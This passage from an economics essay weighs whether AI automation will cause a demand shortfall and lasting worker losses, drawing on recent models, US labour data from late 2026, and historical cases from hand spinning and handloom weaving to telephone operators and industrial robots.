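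Citadel Securities also points out that if an economy's measured output rises, somebody must be buying it. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", but it doesn't rule out a recession, in which firms produce less than they could, and the imagined economy of 2027 does go into one.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer some of these objections in extensions to their model. If owners spend part of their profits on the product, the gap narrows. In the example, if handing jobs over to AI cost nothing, owners would have to spend half of their savings to replace the workers' lost spending. If the AI itself were free, they would have to spend only 35%, so owners can replace that spending more easily when AI is cheaper. When jobs become gradually harder to automate, as in the table, owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

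The basic model also assumes that wages stay constant. When layoffs push pay down, people become cheaper relative to AI and firms automate less. If pay fell to $60, for example, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 18. But lower pay is a poor solution, because people who kept their jobs would earn 40% less. With near-free AI, pay would have to fall almost to zero before automation stopped saving money.

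Better AI doesn't close the gap either. If AI produces more than a person in the same job, each firm automates further to win customers from its rivals, but when all firms do this, none gains market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that buyers still gain from the extra output, a benefit their measure of welfare doesn't include.

Their answer to the objection that they look at only one sector is less convincing. They say the real problem is probably larger, because a dismissed worker buys less from every industry. That is true, but owners and AI suppliers also spend money in other industries. The model counts most of that spending as lost, and it has no central bank.

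### What central banks can do

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a whole economy with a central bank. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and increases the amount the economy can produce by 10%.

If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, the equations in Fornaro and Wolf's model imply that output ends up 7% lower and workers consume about 12% less. If the bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, then with the same technology output ends up 10% higher and workers consume about 4.5% more. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and chose their numbers only to illustrate how much policy could matter.

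Lower interest rates wouldn't bring back the job of a product manager replaced by AI, but they could encourage enough spending elsewhere to create another one, possibly at much lower pay. This contradicts the Citrini memo's claim that lower rates can't fix the problem because AI would still be cheaper than a product manager.

Central banks would still face two difficulties. When machines take over tasks, real wages may have to fall at first to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so the central bank would have to tolerate some inflation to bring real wages down. Once firms have made their investments, weak spending by workers may require very low interest rates, and a central bank can't cut rates much below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would make people cheaper to hire and leave workers with more to spend.

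### A slump or a lasting change in who buys

Suppose an economy can produce $100 worth of goods and services, and workers' income falls from $60 to $40. If owners save much of their extra income and firms don't want to invest it, total spending might fall to $95. Shops and factories would then lay off people whose work AI can't do. A central bank or government can usually shorten such a slump by getting people and firms to spend more.

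If owners spend or invest the extra $20, total spending stays at $100 and nobody loses a job for lack of customers. But owners buy different things than workers do, so the economy might build more data centres and luxury homes and serve fewer restaurant meals. Owners, governments and other firms can then buy what AI makes, which answers Reich's question. Many workers could still be poorer, which is Reich's other complaint, and lower interest rates wouldn't restore their lost share.

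Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, shows that households can lose permanently without any slump. Prices in his model adjust until buyers take everything the economy produces, but consumption still falls in the long run if AI replaces a lot of low-skilled work, makes it harder to move into skilled work and makes existing equipment obsolete, while few households share in the profits. Consumption rises if AI improves productivity by a larger amount and its ownership is more widely spread. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between these outcomes, though he had to assume how AI affects retraining and equipment.

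### The American economy in late 2026

The United States does not seem to be short of buyers overall. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but the labour force also shrank, by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks hiring stalled because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Some people may also have given up looking, in which case the low unemployment rate hides some weakness.

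Prices are clearer evidence. A general shortage of spending normally lowers inflation and interest rates, but inflation was about 3.7%, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists still expected rates to rise. Most policymakers at a summer meeting of central bankers thought demand was already very strong, according to The Next Web (2026). In the Citrini scenario, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds starts to fall from 4.3% towards 3.2% around the end of 2026. However, the scenario's recession doesn't begin until 2027, so low unemployment now can't refute it.

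Some recent US data are consistent with spending moving from households to AI companies. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, less than prices, although a broader measure that includes benefits still outpaced inflation in the third quarter. In November, leisure and hospitality businesses cut 31,000 jobs and shops cut 6,000, while manufacturers, helped by spending on AI, added 13,000 and construction firms added 8,000. But the job changes are small and cover a single month, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

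AI may be supporting household spending for now. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, says that hopes for AI have raised share prices and that shareholders spend more when they feel richer. A fall in AI shares could reduce spending before layoffs do.

Unemployment may also be a poor guide to how much AI is changing the economy. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* describes a survey in which economists expected similar unemployment rates whether AI progressed quickly or slowly, but expected labour's share of income to be several percentage points lower by 2030 if progress was rapid. In *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada paper, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) consider the main challenge for central banks to be distinguishing temporary weakness from lasting change as it happens. A central bank that mistakes lasting change for temporary weakness could cut interest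 rates and cause inflation without increasing employment.

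## Evidence from Britain's Industrial Revolution

Generative AI is too new for anyone to know how long displaced workers' losses will last. Historians usually date Britain's Industrial Revolution from the 1760s to the 1830s, long enough ago to trace how both sellers and buyers fared over several generations. Textiles are the best-documented case. Machines first took over spinning, which turns fibre into yarn, and later weaving, which turns yarn into cloth.

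### The end of hand spinning

Before the machines, women and children spun wool, cotton and flax at home on spinning wheels. A merchant usually supplied the fibre and paid for the yarn by weight or length. Many families spun mostly in winter, when farms had little work for them.

The Cambridge historian Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, were spinning in 1770, probably more than worked in any other job outside farming. He gives this estimate in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*. In *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, Humphries and Schneider (2021) think that by 1750 as many as 20% of women and children spun for at least part of the year.

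Inventors developed three spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s. The spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once, the water frame ran on water power instead of muscle, and the mule made finer yarn. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Machines replaced hand spinners first in cotton, and later in wool and flax.

The new factories needed far fewer people. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs that the machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other work.

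In an article for the *British Academy Review*, Humphries and Schneider explain why so few hand spinners moved into the factories, even though factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century. Hand spinners lived all over the country, while the first mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote places. Mill owners wanted many women and children but few men, so a family that moved might gain work for the wife and lose it for the husband. Many owners took orphans from the parishes instead.

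Nobody collected unemployment figures at the time, so Schneider worked from more than 200 written sources. The most important are three surveys:

- Around 1770 the farming writer Arthur Young toured England and found plenty of work for women. More than half of the places he described had spinning.
- In 1797 Frederick Eden, who studied the poor, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal.
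- In 1834, 1,563 parishes answered questions from a government commission on poor relief. Of these, 34% had little or irregular work for women, and 14% had none. Another answer, that work was seasonal, came from 19% and partly overlaps with the first.

Schneider also compared places that appear in both the first and last surveys. Over 40% of them had spinning around 1770, but none reported it in 1834, when half had little or only irregular work for women.

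These sources describe local conditions but do not count the unemployed, so the number of women without work at any one time is unknown. Parishes answering questions about poverty may have had reasons to stress the lack of work, and Humphries and Schneider note that grain farms were also hiring fewer people. But some parishes blamed the loss of spinning although nobody had asked about it. Spinning also disappeared before men's earnings rose substantially, which is hard to reconcile with other historians' suggestion that women chose to stop working for pay because they preferred housework or leisure. The evidence that work stayed scarce for about fifty years is therefore fairly strong.

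According to testimony from 1794, reproduced by Fordham University, a wife and four children could earn six or seven shillings a week by spinning, until machines left the family with only the father's pay. The lost income was about what a weaver earned in 1770, although Humphries and Schneider warn that some commentators exaggerated spinners' earnings.

Suppose the father earned eight shillings and the others six between them. The family's income then falls from 14 shillings to eight, a loss of 43%. Even if cloth became 80% cheaper, the savings would make up for the lost income only if the family had been spending more than half its budget on cloth. Like the translator in the earlier example, the family lost far more in earnings than it saved from lower prices.

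### Cheaper yarn and cloth

Buyers still gained substantially. Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution* uses prices from the account books of cotton firms in and around Manchester. Between the late 1780s and the mid-1820s, after adjusting for inflation, coarse cotton yarn became 79% cheaper, a medium yarn 86% and a very fine one 93%.

The price of cloth fell more slowly at first because people still wove it by hand. The table gives the price of one standard piece of cotton cloth for printing, in inflation-adjusted shillings. "Weaving" is the price of the cloth minus the price of the yarn in it. This difference covered the weaver's pay and the manufacturer's costs and profit.

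| | Yarn | Weaving | Whole piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1782–85 | 42.9 | 6.1 | 49.0 |
| 1796–1800 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| 1806–10 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| 1811–15 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 19.5 |
| 1826–30 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 9.8 |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

By the end of the century, the yarn in each piece of cloth cost 22.9 shillings less than in the early 1780s, and the piece itself cost 18.1 shillings less. So buyers received about four-fifths of the saving, and weavers and manufacturers shared the rest. By the late 1820s the price of cloth had fallen by slightly more than the price of yarn.

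Competition made this possible. Richard Arkwright, who patented the water frame in 1769, made a fortune while his patent kept rivals out. Imitators began to push yarn prices down even before the patent lapsed in the early 1780s, and prices then fell quickly as the industry expanded. Harley finds no sign of unusually high average profits after that. His profit figures come from only three firms, but all three were successful, so the figures probably overstate what the typical firm earned.

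Low prices brought cotton clothing and furnishings into wide use. But many of the buyers lived abroad, so Napoleon's blockade of British trade hit the industry hard. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites trade figures which imply that a given quantity of British exports bought 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. Foreign customers shared the benefit of the machines that had put women in Britain out of spinning work.

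### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines helped weavers a great deal. Cheap yarn still had to be woven into cloth, so manufacturers competed for weavers, most of whom worked on handlooms in their own cottages. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820.

Their pay also rose steeply at first. Crafts gives a series in pence per week, with 12 pence to the shilling:

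| | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|
| 1770 | 75 pence |
| 1805 (the peak) | 276 pence |
| 1830 | 75 pence |

According to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), weavers and building labourers earned about the same in 1768. In the best years, weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers. By the middle of the nineteenth century, building labourers earned three or four times as much as the remaining handloom weavers, who numbered only 43,000 in 1850. The cost of living had also risen, so 75 pence bought less in 1830 than in 1770.

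The power loom was only one reason for the fall. Harley dates the start of the decline to soon after 1800, when high pay was attracting people from other trades into weaving. The wars with France then disrupted exports. Power looms did not put much pressure on prices until the mid-1820s. Weavers would probably have lost much of their advantage even without the power loom, because so many people could learn the work, but the power loom eliminated the occupation altogether.

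Manufacturers paid weavers by the piece, so weavers had no fixed salary to protect them when rates fell. Their pay collapsed in the 1820s, and their numbers fell afterwards. By contrast, recent payroll data on AI show that employers are hiring fewer young people while salaries have changed little. For self-employed translators and designers, who also charge by the job, the weavers' experience may be a better guide than the payroll data.

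#### How high pay encouraged the power loom

Allen argues that the weavers' high wages helped to cause the bad years that followed, because expensive labour made even a poor machine worth buying. Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making it profitable. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. Its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute on average, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver.

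The slower machine could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, employed women who earned less than handloom weavers, and used another new machine to prepare the yarn, which let one woman and an assistant run two looms.

Allen calculated when a factory owner could have earned a 15% return on such looms:

| If handloom weavers earned | Price of a piece of cloth | Speed the loom needed |
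|---|---|---|
| What they did earn in 1800–14 | 279 pence | 38 crossings a minute |
| The same as a building labourer | 249 pence | 64 crossings a minute |

Looms did not reach the higher speed until 1822, and they reached it partly because manufacturers had been using and improving slower ones for nearly twenty years. Allen thinks that without the weavers' high pay, perhaps nobody would have paid for the development.

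Northern Ireland provides some evidence that cheap labour delays mechanisation. The power looms that wove cotton could also weave linen with small changes, but in the 1840s Ulster's linen makers still used handlooms because labour was so cheap. Famine and emigration then reduced the number of workers, wages rose, and power looms spread in the 1850s.

If Allen is right, when a worker's pay rises because a machine has automated the step before theirs, the extra pay probably won't last. High pay attracts other workers and increases the reward for automating the worker's own step. Human code reviewers, who are scarce today because AI writes so much code, are in a similar position. But AI developers usually improve one general system for many uses, so a reviewer's pay probably has less influence on what they automate next.

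### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses national figures and finds that gains elsewhere did make up for losses like these, but only after two generations. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich while most workers stayed poor.

| | Output per worker | Average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

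Over the whole 120 years, output per worker rose to about 2.8 times its starting level and real wages rose to about 2.5 times theirs, so wages had nearly caught up with output by 1900.

Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce, as in the earlier example where the wage fell from $15 to $12.50 before it doubled. The new methods needed more buildings and equipment than savers had yet paid for, so owners could charge more for the use of existing capital, and workers got little of the gain. Allen estimates that the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the mid-nineteenth. Caselli and Manning's condition that the interest rate stays constant would have failed for decades.

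The high profits eventually ended the pause by funding investment. Workers saved almost nothing, but owners of capital saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents. As profits rose, investment grew from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the mid-nineteenth century there was enough capital for the new methods, and wages began to rise along with output.

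Population growth made the shortage worse, since every new worker needed tools and somewhere to live. When Allen ran the model without population growth, wages rose nearly as fast as output. He therefore thinks the pause would not have happened without both new technology and a growing population. Other historians blame bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive by restricting imports until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the main pattern without any of these, which suggests they were not essential, though they may still have contributed.

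Allen's model is only limited reassurance about AI. Its elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 0.2, so more machinery was of little use without more people to work with it, which is why saving eventually raised wages. If AI can replace people much more easily, owners can keep investing in it without needing more workers, and wages need not catch up as they did then.

### Wages in bread and wages in cloth

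Crafts accepts that workers' living standards rose slowly but disputes that profits grew at their expense. He first corrects the estimated rise in output per worker from 46% to 39%, using Allen's own method. His larger objection is about how to measure wages when comparing them with output.

Dividing a money wage by the price of what workers buy shows how their living standards change, while dividing it by the price of what the country produces shows whether their share of output changes. The two results can differ a great deal when workers mostly buy things other than what their country mainly produces.

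Suppose a worker earns six shillings a day making ten yards of cloth, which sell for one shilling a yard. The worker spends five shillings on bread and one on cloth. A machine then doubles output to twenty yards a day, and competition halves the price to sixpence a yard.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth made in a day | 10 yards | 20 yards |
| Value of that cloth | 10 shillings | 10 shillings |
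| Daily wage | 6 shillings | 6 shillings |
| Wage measured in cloth | 6 yards | 12 yards |
| Cost of the worker's usual purchases | 6 shillings | 5½ shillings |
| Labour's share of the value | 60% | 60% |

Output per worker has doubled, and so has the wage measured in cloth. But the worker can buy only 9% more of the usual mix of bread and cloth. The employer still gets four shillings a day and is no better off. People who buy a lot of cloth, including customers in other countries, gain the most.

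Crafts found a milder version of this in the British figures. The first three columns set 1770 at 100.

| | Output per worker | Wage in what workers bought | Wage in what Britain produced | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% |

By 1840, wages had risen by 40% when adjusted for the prices of what the country produced, but by only 27% when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought. Labour's share of national income fell in the late eighteenth century and then recovered. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, while rents on land fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts describes this as a shift from the old rich to the new rich.

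Allen had to adjust wages for the prices of what workers bought because nobody had yet published a suitable price index for national output. When he checked his result using figures not adjusted for prices, labour's share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But Crafts points out that most other estimates show no such fall. Allen's later work, which used tables from the period showing the incomes of different social classes, put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts therefore seems more likely to be right about labour's share.

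Neither account gives the optimistic argument much support. If Allen is right, owners kept much of the gain for several decades. If Crafts is right, competition passed much of it on to buyers, as the argument requires, but workers received less of it because they spent much of their money on things that had not become cheaper. The same could happen in a country whose firms sell cheap AI services to the world while its workers spend most of their pay on rent and food, even if labour's share of income does not fall.

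Crafts also thinks wages rose slowly mainly because output per worker grew by only 16% in the fifty years to 1820. The famous inventions changed a small part of the economy, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13% of workers. The population was also growing faster than the older economy could have supported. Crafts estimates that such growth would once have cut real wages by about 25%, so a rise of 12% was a fairly good result. Better jobs were appearing too. The share of families in the lower middle class, which included many people in new kinds of work, rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

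Averages like these can miss the spinners. A rise in the father's wage overstates a family's gain if the mother and children have lost their earnings. *Past & Present* published Schneider's estimates only in 2026. An earlier version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), argues that studies of living standards need to include the unemployment that machines caused.

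### The Swing riots and the lack of help

In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England began smashing threshing machines, which separate grain from straw. Farmers received threatening letters in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Threshing by hand had been one of the main winter jobs on grain farms, and Crafts reports that the machines wiped out many labourers' winter earnings. Women had also done much of their spinning in winter, so some village families had lost both of their main sources of winter income. The 1834 survey suggests they had little else to turn to.

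The hand spinners also had little political power. Women could not vote for Parliament, and most farm labourers could not until 1884. Workers had attacked spinning machines in the 1770s. A booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced people, which may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year but refused to limit the machines or support the unemployed. Humphries and Schneider think it refused partly because cheap yarn was raising the earnings of male weavers. In 1809, by contrast, Parliament awarded Cartwright £10,000 because others had copied his power loom.

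Compensation came mainly from local poor relief, and spending on it rose sharply. The reform that followed the 1834 survey tried to reduce reliance on relief by encouraging people to marry later, have fewer children and depend on the husband's wage. It did little to replace the lost work. Economic models in which the winners could easily compensate the losers don't include a reason for the winners to do so, and in this case the losers could not vote for compensation.

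### Who lost, who gained and when

Cheap cloth reached buyers within a few years of the machines, but the first large gains in pay came about half a century after the first large job losses. Hand spinners began losing work in large numbers in the 1780s. On Crafts's figures, the average real wage was only 14% higher in 1830 than in 1770, then rose by 30% over the next twenty years.

Few people lived to see both the job losses and the later gains. A woman who lost her spinning work at 25 in 1785 would have been 70 in 1830. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales was about 41 in the 1810s, according to the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*, although many people who survived childhood lived well beyond that. Her grandchildren would have been much more likely to benefit than she was.

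For handloom weavers the order was reversed, with pay rising first and then falling. A man who started weaving at 20 in 1790 would have been 35 when pay peaked in 1805, and 60 when it was back to 75 pence a week in 1830. Building labourers in Lancashire, whose work no machine took over, gained steadily throughout, while the real pay of farm labourers there hardly changed. How a family fared depended heavily on its work and where it lived.

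Schneider considers hand spinning unusual because it employed so many people and the machines that replaced it were so much more productive. Most inventions have caused less disruption. But some effects of the loss of hand spinning lasted much longer than the shortage of work. Many more families came to depend on a man's wage alone, and Schneider thinks this is probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

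## Evidence from automation since 1900

Twentieth-century records let economists follow displaced workers from one census to the next and compare places that automated with places that did not, which historians of spinning cannot do. In some of the recorded cases buyers gained a great deal, and in others they gained nothing.

### Farm machinery

According to US Department of Agriculture figures, about 41% of American workers farmed in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. Tractors, combine harvesters and cotton pickers took over most of the work, while better seed and fertiliser raised the harvest from each acre.

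Buyers gained a lot from automation. Food took about 43% of an average American family's spending in 1901, compared with 13% today, which leaves another $30 of every $100 for other things. Rising incomes explain part of that change.

Farm labourers, tenants and small farmers lost their livelihoods over several generations. Farming's share of the workforce fell by about 3% a year on average. If people work for about 40 years, retirement alone removes roughly 2.5% of an occupation each year, so much of the decline could happen as farmers retired and their children took jobs in towns. Between 1945 and 1970 the share fell from 16% to 4%, or more than 5% a year, which was probably much harder on people in mid-career. If AI shrank an occupation by 20% a year, retirement would account for very little of the decline.

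### When cheaper products create jobs

Farming lost jobs even as food got cheaper, because people can eat only so much. The economist James Bessen argues that demand eventually reaches a similar limit in many industries, but that employment often grows first. His main examples are American cotton textiles, steel and cars. While a product is expensive, many people want more of it than they can afford. A lower price then raises sales so much that the industry needs more workers, even though each item takes less work. Once most people have enough, further price cuts add few sales, and jobs disappear.

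Suppose labour is the whole cost of cloth, so that the price halves whenever the work per yard halves. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Hours of work per yard | Yards sold | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| ½ | 300 | 150 |
| ¼ | 450 | 113 |
| ⅛ | 500 | 63 |

Each machine saves the same proportion of labour, but the first creates jobs and the later ones destroy them.

Bessen's best-known case is the cash machine. Between 1988 and 2004, he found, the number of tellers in a typical American city branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities. On these figures, cities had about 19 tellers in 2004 for every 20 in 1988. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling the bank's services.

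Cash machines probably don't explain all the new branches, because American law also made it easier for banks to expand across state lines in the 1990s. And teller jobs have fallen considerably since about 2010, as customers began to bank by phone and computer and visited branches less.

Programming and legal advice may be at the early stage, since many people want more of both than they can afford. Cloth took generations to go from the first stage to the last, but if AI cuts a price tenfold in a year or two, an industry could pass through its growth phase before many people have trained to work in it.

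### The price of light

Light is the best-studied example of gains that price indices miss. The usual method tracks the prices of products, such as candles and later bulbs, rather than the price of the light they give. Suppose a candle and a new lamp each cost $1 an evening, but the candle gives 10 units of light and the lamp gives 1,000. If statisticians treat the lamp as a new product and record only its later price changes, the index shows no fall, although light has become 99% cheaper.

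Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, measured the light itself. As BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts, he burned firewood and then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and recorded the glow with a light meter. He could then calculate how long people at different times had to work for the same amount of light. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives his results for 1,000 lumen-hours, about what a modern bulb produces in 54 minutes:

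| | Work needed |
|---|---|
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | less than half a second |

That is a 45,000-fold fall in two centuries. Nordhaus found that traditional indices overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 over the same period.

Living standards did not rise by nearly as much. A typical middle-class household in a city spent about 4% of its income on lighting in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s, according to econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018). If the household of 1800 had kept using the same amount of light, getting it free would have saved only 4% of its income. The rest of the gain came from using more light. Together, the figures imply that an hour's work now pays for up to 11,000 times as much light as it used to, but a bulb left on in an empty hallway is worth far less than the first candle in a dark room.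 Nordhaus does conclude that official figures may have significantly understated the growth of real wages, because light is only one of many things that changed radically.

His calculation concerns buyers only. It leaves out the candle makers and whalers who used to supply the light.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are almost the opposite case, because the evidence about workers is detailed and buyers gained hardly anything. Before dial telephones, an operator connected each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2% of working American women did this job. Most were young and white. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer.

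Inventors had built mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves by the 1880s. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T took nearly a century to automate fully. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones by 1930, 60% by 1940 and the last of them in 1978. Within any one small city, however, engineers made the change in a few minutes by cutting the wires to the switchboard and connecting them to the machine. Similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

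Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to separate the effect of the machines from other changes that affected working women. They compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not, all with up to 100,000 people. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city switched.

#### The women who already had the job

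Women usually changed their names when they married, so they are hard to trace between censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to follow more than 27,000 telephone operators for ten years. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not switched to automatic exchanges, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

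Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 fared worst, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Many younger women would have left work to marry in any case, so the switch affected them less. Because of the switch, operators who were still working were in occupations with about 5% lower typical pay, and were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

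A smaller survey by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, covers the first year after operators lost their jobs. Of 78 in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

#### The women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate hardly changed, and other occupations grew by about as much as telephone work shrank:

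| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16–25 |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.5 points |
| Restaurant workers | +0.8 points |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.5 points |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.1 points |

Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. The youngest workers, aged 16 to 20, moved mostly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

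The estimated change in employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. The growth of the other occupations makes a loss that large less likely. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that young women's wages fell, but they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

#### Jobs without cheaper calls

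Money saved by buyers, the source of new jobs in the optimistic argument, cannot have created jobs when AT&T switched to dialling. The company generally raised its rates after a switch, using the cost of the new equipment to justify the increase to regulators. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the jobs appeared because employers found new uses for young women whom AT&T no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who had struggled to compete with AT&T for staff could now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients.

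This depended on a healthy economy. Young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, and it tended to fall in manufacturing cities, where most of the growing employers wanted men. The state of the economy when AI displaces workers could therefore matter a great deal to them, even if the price of AI services falls as optimists expect.

### Robots and prices

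An industrial robot can weld, paint or assemble without an operator, and a firm can reprogram it for other tasks. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007.

In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries over those years. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour and lowered the prices of what the industries produced. Total employment did not fall significantly, although low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. In an earlier version, summarised in Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, they found that robots raised wages and had no significant effect on the labour share. On these results, robots had most of the effects that the optimistic argument requires.

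Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran the analysis and found that the price result depended heavily on including industries with hardly any robots. Nearly all the robots were in manufacturing, but the original sample also covered farming, mining, construction, education and utilities. In the full sample, prices in the most robot-intensive industries fell by about 40% relative to the least robot-intensive. Among manufacturing industries alone, the difference was about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

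The original result may therefore reflect the difference between factories and schools more than the effect of robots. Goods tend to become cheaper relative to services such as education even without robots, as with the shirt and the haircut.

Graetz and Michaels's measure of robot use made this worse. They ranked industries by the number of robots added, so a rise of 45 percentiles counted the same anywhere in the ranking. But the gap between the 5th percentile and the median was 0.09 robots per million hours of work, while the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was 7.8, almost 90 times as large.

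When Bekhtiar and colleagues also allowed for the age and sex of the workforce, they found that robots raised productivity among factories but still had no clear effect on prices, and wages seemed to fall. For 2008 to 2015 they found no significant effects. So there is fair evidence that robots made factories more productive, but only weak evidence that buyers paid less as a result.

### Robots and jobs in American towns

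Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied places instead of industries. They divided the United States into 722 commuting areas and estimated each area's exposure to robots based on the industries it had before robots spread. Detroit, with its car factories, was the most exposed. They used data on which industries were adopting robots in Europe to avoid mistaking some American problem for the effect of robots.

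Between 1990 and 2007, in areas that gained one more robot per thousand workers, the share of the population in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages fell by 0.77%, compared with areas that gained none. About six jobs were lost for each robot. Factory workers lost most, but jobs also disappeared in shops, construction and personal services, probably because people who had lost pay spent less locally. The wage losses were clearest among the lowest-paid third of workers, but no group gained, not even people with postgraduate degrees.

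The loss persisted. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40% smaller but the effect on wages was about 40% larger. They suggest that some people found work again as wages in these areas continued to fall.

#### Why the national loss is smaller

A comparison of two towns shows only the difference between them. If robots make cars cheaper, people in both towns gain as buyers, and that shared gain drops out of the comparison. Both rows below would look the same to a researcher:

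| | Wages in a town with robots | Wages in a town without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain to other towns | −0.77% | 0% | 0.77% |
| Cheaper goods and shared profits | −0.42% | +0.35% | 0.77% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo think the second row is closer to the truth. After allowing for cheaper goods and for profits that go to shareholders around the country, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages nationally by 0.42%, and that each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs instead of six. Employers installed about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, which implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs.

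Unlike the local figures, which come from data, the shared gain comes from a model that assumes, among other things, that a robot cuts the cost of a task by 30%. In the simplest task model, with a fixed stock of capital, a saving that small lowers the average wage, so robots were more like self-checkouts than like near-free AI. If AI cuts the cost by 80% or more and sellers pass the saving on, the shared gain could make the national effect positive, even while the most exposed towns lose.

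Findings from other countries differ on which workers lose most. Bekhtiar and colleagues cite German research in which robots mostly hurt young people entering the labour market, while Feigenbaum and Gross cite work by Anders Humlum in which older displaced workers lost most. This may depend on how easily firms can dismiss people. Where dismissal is hard, a firm that needs fewer workers stops hiring, as many American firms exposed to AI also seem to have done.

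### French firms

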